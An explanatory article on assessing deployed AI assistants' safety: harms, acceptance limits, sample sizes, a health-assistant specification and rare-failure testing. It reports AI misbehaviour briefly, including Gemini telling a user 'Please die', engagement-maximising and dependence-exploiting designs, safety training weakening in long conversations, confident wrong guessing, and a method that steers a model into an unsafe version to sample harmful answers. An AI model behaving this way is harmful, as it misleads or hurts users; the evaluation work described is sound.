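# How to judge whether a deployed AI assistant is safe: technical failures, harms to people, and benefits

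## What is being judged, and what counts as harm

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that people address in ordinary language and use for advice and tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. Some assistants only converse, while others also act on a person's behalf by searching the web, filling in forms or sending messages. People use them privately, and hospitals, insurers and other organisations give them to staff and customers. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant is safe has to decide exactly what they are judging and which kinds of harm count before looking at any test result.

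Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user in line with that user's expectations. They preferred this to defining an assistant as a system that can do what its user expects, because a system that sent the wrong email would then not count as an assistant. Under the functional definition, it is a malfunctioning assistant, and evaluators can judge it against what it was supposed to do.

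### The deployed product

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output, and a system is the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

The parts around a model can change what a user receives even when the model stays the same. Suppose a man's left calf is sore and swollen two days after a long flight. Most sore calves are strains, but this pattern can mean a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs and kill, so he should see a doctor the same day. He describes the pain to an assistant and asks what to do. If the deployer, the organisation that provides the assistant to users, has given the model a standing instruction to keep answers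 short, the model may not ask about recent travel. Memory of earlier conversations might include the flight even if he doesn't mention it. An interface that folds long answers may hide the sentence about clots behind a "read more" button. The outcome also depends on the man, who decides what to mention and whether to believe the reply.

Safety engineers have long treated safety this way. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) describes safety as an emergent property of the whole system in use, which can't be calculated by adding up the safety of the components. On this account, calling a model's training data "safe" means nothing without the context of use. However, Gabriel and colleagues found that existing evaluations tended to cover only the model, and they called for tests of how people interact with assistants and how assistants affect society.

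A verdict on one product therefore does not carry over to another that runs on the same model. It also eventually goes out of date, because developers keep changing models, filters and connected tools after release.

### Hazard, failure, harm and risk

A hazard is a condition of the system or its use that can lead to harm. In the man's case, the hazard is that the assistant answers questions about leg pain without asking about recent travel.

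A technical failure is an output or action that does not meet a stated technical requirement. If the deployer requires the assistant to recommend same-day care whenever a user reports one swollen calf, the answer "probably a strain, rest it for a week" is a technical failure, whether the user has a clot or a strain. Human-level harm is damage in a person's life, such as injury, distress, dependence, lost skill or lost money. If the user has a clot and it reaches their lung, that is a human-level harm. "Human-level" here refers to effects on people, not to how capable the AI is.

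Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Ranking two harms by risk requires both, because a night of needless worry may be common but mild, while a clot in the lung is rare but can be fatal.

In an invented example, 200 people with a clot in the leg describe their symptoms to the assistant in one month, and 20 of them then put off seeing a doctor. The deployer adds a safeguard, a fixed set of questions about travel, surgery and earlier clots, and the number who delay falls to 5. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the available safeguards are in place. Here it is 5 delays in 200, combined with the harm a delay can do to someone with a clot. Whether that is a good result depends on the comparator, which is what the same people would have done without the assistant, such as searching the web, seeing a professional or doing nothing. If 15 of the 200 would have delayed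 after a web search, the assistant causes five extra delays without the safeguard and prevents ten with it. Bengio and colleagues use the related terms "marginal risk", for the risk a model adds to what existing technology already poses, and "uplift study", for a comparison of people who have the AI with people who have a baseline such as ordinary internet access.

A side effect is an unwanted effect on people that results from ordinary, intended use. For example, the man might recover, start asking the assistant about every ache, and sleep worse as a result, even if every answer he reads is correct.

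### Four combinations of failure and harm

Failure and harm can occur together or apart, which gives four possible outcomes for the man with the swollen calf.

| | Someone comes to harm | No one comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant fails a requirement** | The answer is "strain". He waits, and the clot reaches his lung. | The answer is "strain". His wife does not believe it and drives him to hospital. |
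| **The assistant meets every requirement** | Every answer is correct. Over months he comes to depend on it for reassurance and grows more anxious. | The answer is "see a doctor today". He goes, and treatment works. |

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a technical failure that harmed people. A benefits programme in the US state of Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Many people lost care hours although their health had not changed. Despite repeated complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

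AI systems commonly fail in laboratories without harming anyone. Gabriel and colleagues describe an experiment with Gopher, an early language model. Researchers showed it ten examples in which the correct response was to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6. Nobody was harmed, but the same fault would be serious in a product that calculates drug doses. Laboratory failures like this are useful as warnings, but they are a poor way to estimate harm.

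No one files a report when an assistant completes a task without failing or causing harm, such as booking the restaurant table its user wanted. Collections of incident reports therefore leave out the uses that went well, so they cannot show how often an assistant causes harm.

Harm without failure is the hardest of the four to deal with. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and uses the term "integration harm" for cases where a working system's ordinary operation hurts people in the setting where it is used. For example, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound, in 2016. An evaluation published in 2024 found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level. Officers then reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest. This could happen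 even if the detector made no mistakes. In medicine, Britain's National Health Service uses Dora, an automated telephone assistant, to hold clinical consultations with patients. Fearnley and colleagues cite a study which warned that, if Dora took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and could burn out sooner. This warning was a forecast rather than a measured result.

Such harms are hard to catch. A technical test checks whether an output meets a requirement, and here every output does. The damage also tends to build up without any single event to report. Hoffmann left over-reliance on AI in education and the effects of AI companions on relationships out of the study because they rarely appear as separate incidents. Hoffmann also suspects that the database under-records integration harm in general, since it draws on journalism. It is also hard to show that the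 assistant caused the harm. The man might have become anxious about his health anyway, and we could only find out by comparing him with similar people who did not use the assistant. Definitions of safety can also exclude these cases. Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, and the anxious man's case involves neither, although they do discuss risks from changed human behaviour under a separate heading.

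The line between the two kinds of harm also depends on what the people who wrote the requirements thought to include. If the deployer had required the assistant to notice repeated requests for reassurance and respond differently, the man's growing anxiety would have followed a technical failure. An assistant that "worked as designed" may therefore have caused a harm that nobody thought to design for. Evaluators can test for some of these harms, but only after someone has studied users and noticed them.

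### An early map of the harms

Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, drew up one of the first broad accounts of what assistants might do to people. In their chapter on influence, meaning the ways an assistant can shape beliefs and behaviour, they list five kinds of harm:

- Physical and psychological harms include worse distress in a vulnerable user, unhealthy diets and self-harm.
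- Privacy harms follow when a user discloses personal details, and can end in identity theft or discrimination.
- Economic harms affect income, work and control over money. One example is the earnings a person forgoes by spending too long with an assistant built to hold attention.
- Sociocultural and political harms range from the end of a valued friendship to the manipulation of voters.
- Self-actualisation harms hinder a person's pursuit of a fulfilling life, for instance when someone hands over important choices or loses skills through disuse.

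A separate chapter on relationships with assistants adds four risks: direct emotional or physical harm, fewer opportunities for personal development, exploitation of emotional dependence, and material dependence, in which a person relies on the assistant for practical needs.

The list is useful for identifying hazards because it covers much more than wrong answers. It gives little information about how often any of these harms occurs. The authors called their method speculative and acknowledged that subject experts had done most of the writing, so many of their conjectures still needed to be tested through experiments and against the views of affected people. Researchers have since begun to measure some of the harms, including dependence and distress. The categories also overlap. Time lost to an engaging assistant could count as economic harm, self-actualisation harm or both, so an assessor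 who adds up categories may count one injury twice.

### Does psychological harm belong to safety?

System safety is an engineering discipline that spread through nuclear power, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s. Its practitioners call a system safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. By harm they have mostly meant physical damage to people, property and, more recently, the environment. This narrow focus had advantages, because almost everyone agrees that physical injury is bad, and investigators can see it and count it.

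Fearnley and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that this is too narrow for AI, because a chatbot can hurt someone through words alone. They cite a user who asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents and received a message that called the user a burden on society and ended "Please die." They also point to social media, where evidence of distress among users led lawmakers to widen the idea of online safety. The British Parliament defined harm as "physical or psychological" in the Online Safety Act of 2023. Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and they deliberately set the threshold low enough to include frustration. A system that causes some frustration can still be safe, because the test remains whether the risk is acceptable.

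They do not cover systemic harms, such as discrimination across a society or the erosion of democracy. These develop slowly and depend on politics and economics as well as on the product, and the authors doubt that existing methods of risk assessment can handle them. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, by contrast, argued in *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe also means dealing with risks to human rights, social justice and democracy.

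If the threshold for harm is low enough to include frustration, an assistant does harm even when it properly declines to guess at a diagnosis. The judgement of safety then depends entirely on what is "acceptable". Engineers have decades of practice in setting that limit for injuries but very little for distress.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the concept of "safety" has widened. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to expand over time to cover milder cases and new kinds of harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children and now also covers conduct between adults at work. In AI, safety has expanded to cover milder harms, such as harm to emotional wellbeing, and new kinds, such as social injustice and human extinction.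 Fearnley and Habli see benefits in this, because assessors look at more of what can go wrong and developers have to state which harms their safety arguments cover. The drawbacks they list are an overloaded discipline, quarrels between factions and a word that may stop meaning anything definite. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

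Fearnley and Habli also co-wrote *Risk of What?*, so their later paper is not an independent check on it. The two papers differ, however, on the traditional definition, which the later paper says includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma. If that is right, the disagreement is more about how mild psychological harm can be and still count than about whether it belongs to safety at all.

There is a strong case for including psychological harm when a product's main output is conversation. An assessor can avoid much of the vagueness by naming a harm that can be measured, such as "more nights of poor sleep", instead of "reduced wellbeing". Lost savings and lost skills fall outside the York definition of safety, but they are still human-level harms, so a full assessment has to count them. A report can leave a subject out of scope without dismissing it. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias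 and privacy from their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, and left those subjects to other bodies.

### Who judges

Hoffmann distinguishes the developer, who builds the AI, from the deployer and the user. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot on GPT-5 for an insurance company, the insurer is the deployer and its customers are the users.

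Users ask whether to act on an answer and whether their habit of using the assistant is doing them good. The man with the swollen calf cannot inspect the test results, but he knows things about his body and sleep that no tester does. Deployers ask whether this product, with these instructions, leaves their own patients or customers better off than the comparator would, and whether they can defend the remaining risk. Those questions can leave out other people the product affects. Hoffmann describes a scheduling system at Starbucks that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic and saved the company money, but gave workers unstable hours and incomes.

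A regulator has to consider everyone the product affects, including people who never chose to use it, and has to decide what evidence to demand and from whom. Scale alone can change whether an assistant is judged safe. Suppose an assistant seriously harms one user in 50,000. A single user might reasonably ignore the risk. A clinic with 5,000 patients would expect 0.1 cases and would probably never see one. Across ten million users, the assistant would seriously harm 200 people, and only someone with data from many deployers could find them.

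## The order of the assessment, and the limits to set before testing

Assessing an assistant takes several kinds of work, from running scripted questions through the model to following its users for months. The order matters. Early results steer the later tests, and an assessor who sets a limit after seeing the results can easily fit the limit to them. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the use, the users, the comparator and the limits. For an assistant that advises on symptoms, the assessor writes down who will ask, what they would do without it, and how many people with a possible clot it may wrongly tell to wait.
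2. Test the technical attributes, which are properties that a tester can check without studying users, such as accuracy, consistency and security.
3. Assess the human-level harms that remain, by studying what people do with the answers and what happens to them.
4. Measure the benefits against the same comparator.
5. Weigh the benefits against the harms.
6. Decide whether to release, restrict, change or withdraw the assistant, and record who accepted the residual risk.
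7. Monitor the assistant in use, and go back to an earlier step when the product, its users or the evidence changes.

Engineers in older safety-critical industries work in much the same order. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how they scope the system and its setting, list the hazards, assess the risks, reduce them, monitor them and document what remains. Steps 4 and 5 are additions to that order, because a list of hazards cannot show whether a risk is worth taking. The paper criticises work on AI safety for starting too late, with tests on a finished model. It argues that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only part of the evidence. An insurer that buys a finished model has no say in how it was trained, so the insurer's own decisions begin with step 1.

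### Why technical tests come early

Technical tests are easier to repeat than user studies. A clinician might need several weeks to write 500 descriptions of symptoms, each with the correct advice, but then a tester can run them all overnight whenever the developer changes the model. A study with 500 users needs recruitment, consent and payment every time.

They also protect people. If an assistant tells every scripted patient with a blood clot to rest at home, there is no good reason to let real patients try it.

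Later harm is also easier to explain if the assistant has already passed its technical tests. Suppose 12 of 100 people with signs of a clot put off seeing a doctor during a user study. If the assessors already know that the assistant recommends same-day care whenever it has the facts, they can look for causes in the conversation, such as people not mentioning a recent flight or not believing the advice. Without that knowledge, they would first have to read every transcript to separate bad answers from good answers that people ignored.

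The distinction between testing a system and studying its users owes much to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), which sorts safety evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and parts such as its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system, including whether it works for them and whether it has unintended effects on them. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. The paper's main example is false information. Evaluators can test how often a system produces it, study users to find out whether they believe it, and study society to look for damage to trust in shared media. The paper calls capability testing "critical, but insufficient" because it gives early warning of harm but cannot show whether the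 harm occurs.

A more recent argument for starting with inexpensive tests comes from European law, which forbids regulators from imposing burdens out of proportion to their purpose. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes tiered testing, in which an evaluator begins with inexpensive methods, such as multiple-choice questions, and moves to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a higher risk. The paper illustrates this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The least expensive test shows the model which pieces of code contain the planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real software, so the evaluator may be able to stop. Success is only weak evidence of danger, so it calls for a more realistic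 and more expensive test.

Tiered testing has to be adjusted before it fits an assistant's advice. Mougan and colleagues wrote about dangerous capabilities, where failing an easy test is good news because it suggests that the model lacks the capability. An evaluator can sometimes stop there and conclude that the risk is low. With health advice, an assistant that misjudges a clot when a tester gives it every relevant fact will probably also misjudge it when a worried man leaves out his flight, so failure on the easy test is a reason to stop and repair the product. A pass is only weak evidence that the advice is safe, so the evaluator can finish after the easy test only by rejecting the assistant.

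Waters reaches a similar order in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, by analogy with Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Controlled tests form the base of a pyramid, and each step up is more realistic but less controlled. None of these authors compared different orders in practice, so the case for starting with technical tests rests on argument.

### The case against a strict sequence

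Weidinger and colleagues describe their three layers as "not sequential" and say that evaluators can work on all of them at the same time.

One reason to avoid a strict sequence is that the users determine which attributes matter. An assistant for hospital pharmacists must give exact doses. One for parents who are up at night with a sick child must understand half-finished sentences and ask about the right symptoms. A tester who doesn't know which of these groups will use the product may spend the whole budget on the wrong attribute. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends that researchers first define which behaviour they want to understand, and in which setting, and only then begin field testing, in which they watch people use an AI system over several sessions.

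An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute goes further and reverses the usual direction of risk analysis. It proposes that assessors begin with the harms they expect, then search the whole system, including the people in it, for hazards that could produce them. Otherwise, it argues, each company fixes its own component and the total harm may not fall. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

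Starting from harm can change the technical test. The essay cites reports of chatbot users whose mental health suffered, and evidence that a model's safety training becomes less effective in long conversations. A tester who begins with the model might try a harmful request once, see a refusal and record a pass, while one who begins with a distressed person talking to the assistant for hours would try the same request after two hundred messages.

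The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried several kinds of test on the same products. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to attack the product deliberately, and field testing to examine how people normally use it. NIST (2025) reported example risk scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. An application meant to discuss television series without spoilers scored 2.29 on scripted prompts and 4.29 with ordinary users. A meal planner's score was lower with ordinary users (2.80) than on scripted prompts (6.30).

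Scoring could explain part of these gaps, because the field scores include users' own ratings and the scripted scores do not. On expert labels alone, however, the television application still rises to 3.58 and the meal planner still falls to 3.56. The script contained only three prompts for the television application and eight for the meal planner, so the pilot is weak evidence about the size of the difference. It does show that a scripted test can err in either direction. Similarly, in one trial of medical advice, models that did well when tested alone did not help their users.

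Assessors might also stop once the technical tests are done. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed computing papers that proposed ways to measure whether AI systems respect ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and trust, and found 791 measures in 257 papers. Of the measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs; some assessed more than one. The review found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring.

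One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It can reveal a hazard, but it doesn't show whether anyone read the completions or was hurt by them. Rismani and colleagues therefore want evaluators to separate measures of hazards from measures of harm.

The review is limited evidence about today's assistants because it covers papers collected up to February 2024, focuses on systems built for a single application, and relies on two researchers' judgement to link each measure to a hazard and a harm. It also counts measures that researchers had published rather than observing what companies do. Still, Weidinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in the generative AI evaluations they knew of by October 2023, most of which were in the capability layer. Together, the two reviews make it plausible that an assessor will find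 many existing tools for step 2 and far fewer for step 3.

### Combining a gate with a loop

Assessors can study people while technical testing is still under way, as long as the public does not use a new assistant or feature until it has passed the tests for faults that could injure people. Waiting until all technical testing ends would be too late, because what needs testing depends on the users. Running everything at once would expose people to faults that an overnight test would have caught. Work that exposes nobody to the product can start on the first day, such as interviewing future users, reading records of calls to a nurse line and measuring how well people manage with a web search.

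In this loop, findings from users lead to new tests. Suppose a supervised trial shows that people rarely mention a recent flight unless asked. The developer then requires the assistant to ask about travel, and the testers write new cases in which the fact stays hidden until the assistant asks. They also rerun the old cases, since a change that improves one answer can make another worse. This repetition is practical only because the technical tests take few resources. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar loop in its framework for robots. Experts on the setting where the robot would work examine the developers' documentation, and if the robot is not good enough for the role, it goes back for more development and testing.

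If an assistant is already in use, requiring it to pass technical tests before launch comes too late to protect its current users. Technical tests and user studies then have to run at the same time, and a failed test leads to restricting or withdrawing the assistant instead of delaying its launch.

This mix answers the objection about users, but only part of the worry about stopping early. A deployer short of money can still pass the gate and skip the rest of the assessment. Writing down the limits on human-level harm at the start helps, because anyone who reads the file can see which ones nobody has measured. Official methods are also moving towards tests that fit the setting. NIST (2026) took comments until October on a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon, which UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes as a flexible four-stage method for designing tests around a system's real risks.

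### How to write acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a limit on risk, written down before testing, that the assistant must meet. Rismani and colleagues found an explicit criterion for only 26.9% of the measures in their review, and few papers discussed where to set the threshold. Without a criterion, nobody can say whether an assistant that gave wrong advice in 3% of cases passed the test.

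A usable criterion specifies the people, the event, its severity, the highest acceptable rate, the comparator and the method of measurement. A test can show that an assistant has broken the rule "among users over 65 with signs of a clot, tell no more than 2% to wait", but not the rule "be safe for older users".

Assessors need a severity scale first, so that they do not trade a death against a large number of small annoyances without noticing. A simple one could have four levels:

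| Level | Effect on the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor and brief | An hour of needless worry |
| 2 | Full recovery, at a real cost | An unnecessary night in an emergency department |
| 3 | Serious, with slow or partial recovery | A hospital stay after a delayed diagnosis |
| 4 | Death or permanent disability | A clot that reaches the lungs and kills |

The scale grades outcomes, but a technical test produces only answers. A cautious way to connect them is to grade each wrong answer by the worst outcome that could credibly follow. Telling someone with a possible clot to wait is then level 4, even if most people who receive that advice turn out to have a strain.

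Health advice can be wrong in two directions, and each needs its own limit. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than a case needs, and over-triage means advising more. An assistant that tells everyone to go to hospital never under-triages, so it would pass if the only limit were on under-triage.

Each criterion also has to measure what matters. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study showing that a test for harmful stereotypes included harmless word pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A health assistant could meet a requirement to mention doctors by adding "consult a doctor" to every reply. A better test is whether the reply states how soon this person needs care.

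#### Rates and sample sizes

Percentages can hide how many people a limit affects. Suppose 200 people who need care the same day talk to an insurer's assistant each month. A limit of 2% allows the assistant to tell up to four of them to wait each month, or 48 a year. The person who approves the limit should see those numbers.

The test must also be large enough to check the limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 2%, this chance drops below 5% at 149 cases, so 149 cases without a failure are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 2%. Fifty cases are too few, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would pass all of them more than a third of the time. If the assistant fails once, the tester needs about 240 cases in total to support the same claim. These figures assume that the test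 cases resemble the ones real users bring, which only a study of users can confirm.

#### The comparator

The assessor has to ask or observe the actual users to find out what they would do without the assistant, because almost any assistant looks good compared with doing nothing and bad compared with an hour with a specialist.

Without the assistant, people would often do a mixture of things. For example, 60% of an insurer's members with urgent symptoms might search the web, 25% might call a nurse line and 15% might wait and see. If 8% of the searchers, 3% of the callers and 20% of those who wait would put off urgent care for too long, the average is 8.55%. An assistant would beat that average if 6% of its users delayed too long, but members who would have called the nurse would then delay twice as often. The insurer would do better to keep the nurse line easy to reach than to rely on the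 average.

The alternatives an assistant is compared with also change. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links, so an old measurement of how well people do with a web search may no longer hold.

#### Separate results for each group

An overall rate can hide a failure that mostly affects one group. Suppose testers run 1,000 urgent cases, 900 in fluent English and 100 in the words of people still learning English. The assistant misses nine in each set. The overall rate is 1.8%, which meets a 2% limit, but the learners' rate is 9%.

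Each group needs an absolute limit, and a limit on the difference between groups can be added. Rismani and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from fairness research that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. But an assistant that missed 9% of urgent cases in every group would satisfy any rule that only compares groups.

#### Below the limit

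The deployer still has a duty to reduce risk after the assistant meets the limit. Under the British regulatory principle "as low as reasonably practicable", as Feakins and colleagues explain it, the person responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If one more question about recent travel would prevent half of the remaining delays, the deployer should add it even though the assistant already passes. The principle also requires a named person to accept the remaining risk, since a risk that is everyone's responsibility in a company is easy to overlook.

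### Limited, justified and modifiable risk

Rates and groups do not determine what makes the remaining risk acceptable. NIST's guidance and the EU's AI Act both use the idea of acceptable risk without fully settling what it means, and van Lier and colleagues try to fill that gap. Writing about autonomous robots that keep learning after release, they argue that no method can fully align such robots with human values, so some incidents are unavoidable. They compare the problem to building a playground, where some child will eventually fall, but the builder can avoid great heights and hard ground. An unavoidable risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if the judgement that it is acceptable can still be revised.

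A risk is limited when there are credible bounds on the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, van Lier and colleagues consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether those effects are reversible, and whether small risks add up. They would sooner tolerate a fairly frequent failure that is easy to repair than a rare catastrophic one.

This condition is the hardest to carry over to an assistant. A robot without an arm cannot hand anyone the wrong pills, but an assistant that only converses has no body to restrict, and most of the harm it can do depends on what the user does next. Deployers can instead limit its tasks, for example by blocking dose calculations, not letting it cancel appointments, or passing emergencies to a nurse. The point about small risks adding up applies even more strongly to an assistant than to a single robot in one building,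 because a fault in the shared model can reach all its users on the same day.

Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues borrow a distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may use a technology only because they lack information or a realistic alternative, so its popularity does not prove that the risk is fair. Likewise, someone who asks an AI assistant about a swollen leg because the next appointment is three weeks away has not freely accepted the risk of a wrong answer.

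A judgement is modifiable when people can revise it as conditions change. For example, playground equipment that was once harmless has burned children as summers have grown hotter. Assistants are easier to correct than machines, because a developer can update every copy at once instead of issuing a recall. But an update the deployer did not ask for can also change an approved product overnight. For assistants, the condition therefore requires advance notice of updates, a way to return to the previous version, and records of what happened to users, without which the deployer has no evidence for revising its judgement.

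The order of release that van Lier and colleagues propose transfers less well to general-purpose assistants, which are already in private use. The robots would first work in organisations such as hospitals and museums, where staff can watch and intervene, and would enter private homes only later. A deployer of a new health assistant can still follow this order by starting in a clinic with staff present. The framework is a conceptual proposal, and van Lier and colleagues left systems based on language models to future work. The three conditions are useful questions for whoever signs off the residual risk, but they do not produce a number.

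### A specification for a health assistant

A hypothetical insurer plans an assistant to help adult members, in English or Spanish, decide how soon to seek care. The assistant is allowed to explain symptoms and book appointments, but not to diagnose, prescribe or change a dose. Assessors compare it with the mix of web search, nurse line and waiting described above, and report results separately for each of the three.

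The insurer sets limits for four groups: members over 65, members who write in Spanish, members who describe symptoms briefly or with misspellings, and everyone else. The values below only illustrate the form. Real limits would have to be based on clinical evidence and members' views.

| What the insurer limits | How it measures this | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage of cases that need same-day care | Scripted cases with all the facts | 2% in each group |
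| The same error when a key fact emerges only if the assistant asks | Scripted conversations | 4% in each group |
| Over-triage of cases that need only self-care | Scripted cases | 20% in each group |
| Urgent care delayed for too long | Supervised user study | No higher than with the comparator, in any group |
| Poor sleep from worry about health | Survey before use and after three months | No greater increase than among similar members without the assistant |
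| Level 3 or 4 harm that may have followed from advice | Reports and follow-up after release | One case starts a review within two days |

The first three rows form the gate. Even if the assistant misses nothing, the first row requires at least 149 cases in each group, or 596 in total. The insurer then tries the assistant with members in a clinic, where a nurse checks the advice before anyone leaves. If the assistant passes the scripted tests but members delay more than they would with the comparator, the insurer does not release it and uses the transcripts to write new test cases.

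The specification must also cover uses that the insurer did not intend. The Knight Institute's authors point out that car makers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even where a contract forbids it. A line in the terms of use is therefore not a sufficient safeguard. Four uses are easy to foresee:

- A parent asks about a child. The assistant gives the same emergency warnings and connects the parent to a children's nurse line, and the scripted cases include children.
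- A member asks whether to double or stop a prescribed medicine. The assistant suggests no dose and offers a call with a pharmacist.
- A member who began by asking about sleep mentions suicide an hour later. The assistant offers immediate contact with a crisis service, and testers place the disclosure late in long conversations as well as at the start.
- A member asks about the same harmless ache every night. The assistant notices the repetition and offers an appointment instead of another round of reassurance.

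The maker of a general-purpose assistant needs similar entries even if it never meant to offer medical advice. Van Lier and colleagues treat a chatbot asked for medical advice as a standard case of a system in a role beyond its technical capacities. The maker can improve the system until it fits that role or restrict what it does there, but people will keep asking it for medical advice.

The insurer's medical director signs the specification before testing begins. If the results allow it, the director then accepts the residual risk in writing. This approval lapses when the developer changes the model, the insurer adds a language or a connected tool, or more than 5% of conversations in a month concern a use that the specification does not list.

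## Testing the technical attributes

The gate in the insurer's specification covers only the urgency of the advice. A full technical test also covers whether the assistant gets facts right, gives the same answer when asked twice, copes with rewording, blocks what it should block, protects private data and, if it can take actions, does only what the user asked for. For each of these, testers generally choose inputs, write down what counts as a failure, run the product and count the failures.

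### What a clean test proves

The insurer's sample sizes came from (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that an assistant with a true failure rate of *p* has no failures in *n* independent trials. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with seeing no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

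| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a service with a million conversations a day would fail about ten times a day.

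The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. Running one scripted case 300 times shows almost nothing about how the assistant handles other cases. The rule also does not apply to attacks, because attackers search for an input that fails instead of picking inputs at random.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

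A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely a thousand times and harmfully the next. Testing each question only once can therefore miss harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

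Drawing 10,000 samples for every question costs too much for routine testing. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events, in four steps:

1. Build an unsafe version of the model. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless text, then added the difference while the model was writing, which made harmful answers more common.
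2. Draw answers from the unsafe version and mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the unsafe version.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of answers drawn.

The estimated rate of harmful answers, from *k* answers sampled from the unsafe version, is (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, *p* is the answer's probability under the original model and *q* is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is on average 0.0005 times as likely to produce them. The estimated rate is then 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If we had instead sampled 500 answers from the original model and found none harmful, we could only have concluded from the rule of three that the rate was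 below 0.6%.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the method needs access to the model's internal activity and word probabilities, so an insurer that rents a model would normally have to ask the developer to run the method. It also measures the risk for only one question at a time. Angell and colleagues used the statistics of extreme values to predict the risk on questions they had not tested, but their predictions still require a sample of questions like the ones users will ask.

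### Accuracy and guessing

An accuracy test measures the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly. How it handles the rest also matters, because a user who is told "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but a user who is given a confident wrong answer may act on it.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, measures both. Its questions cover fields such as health, law, business and software engineering. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know.

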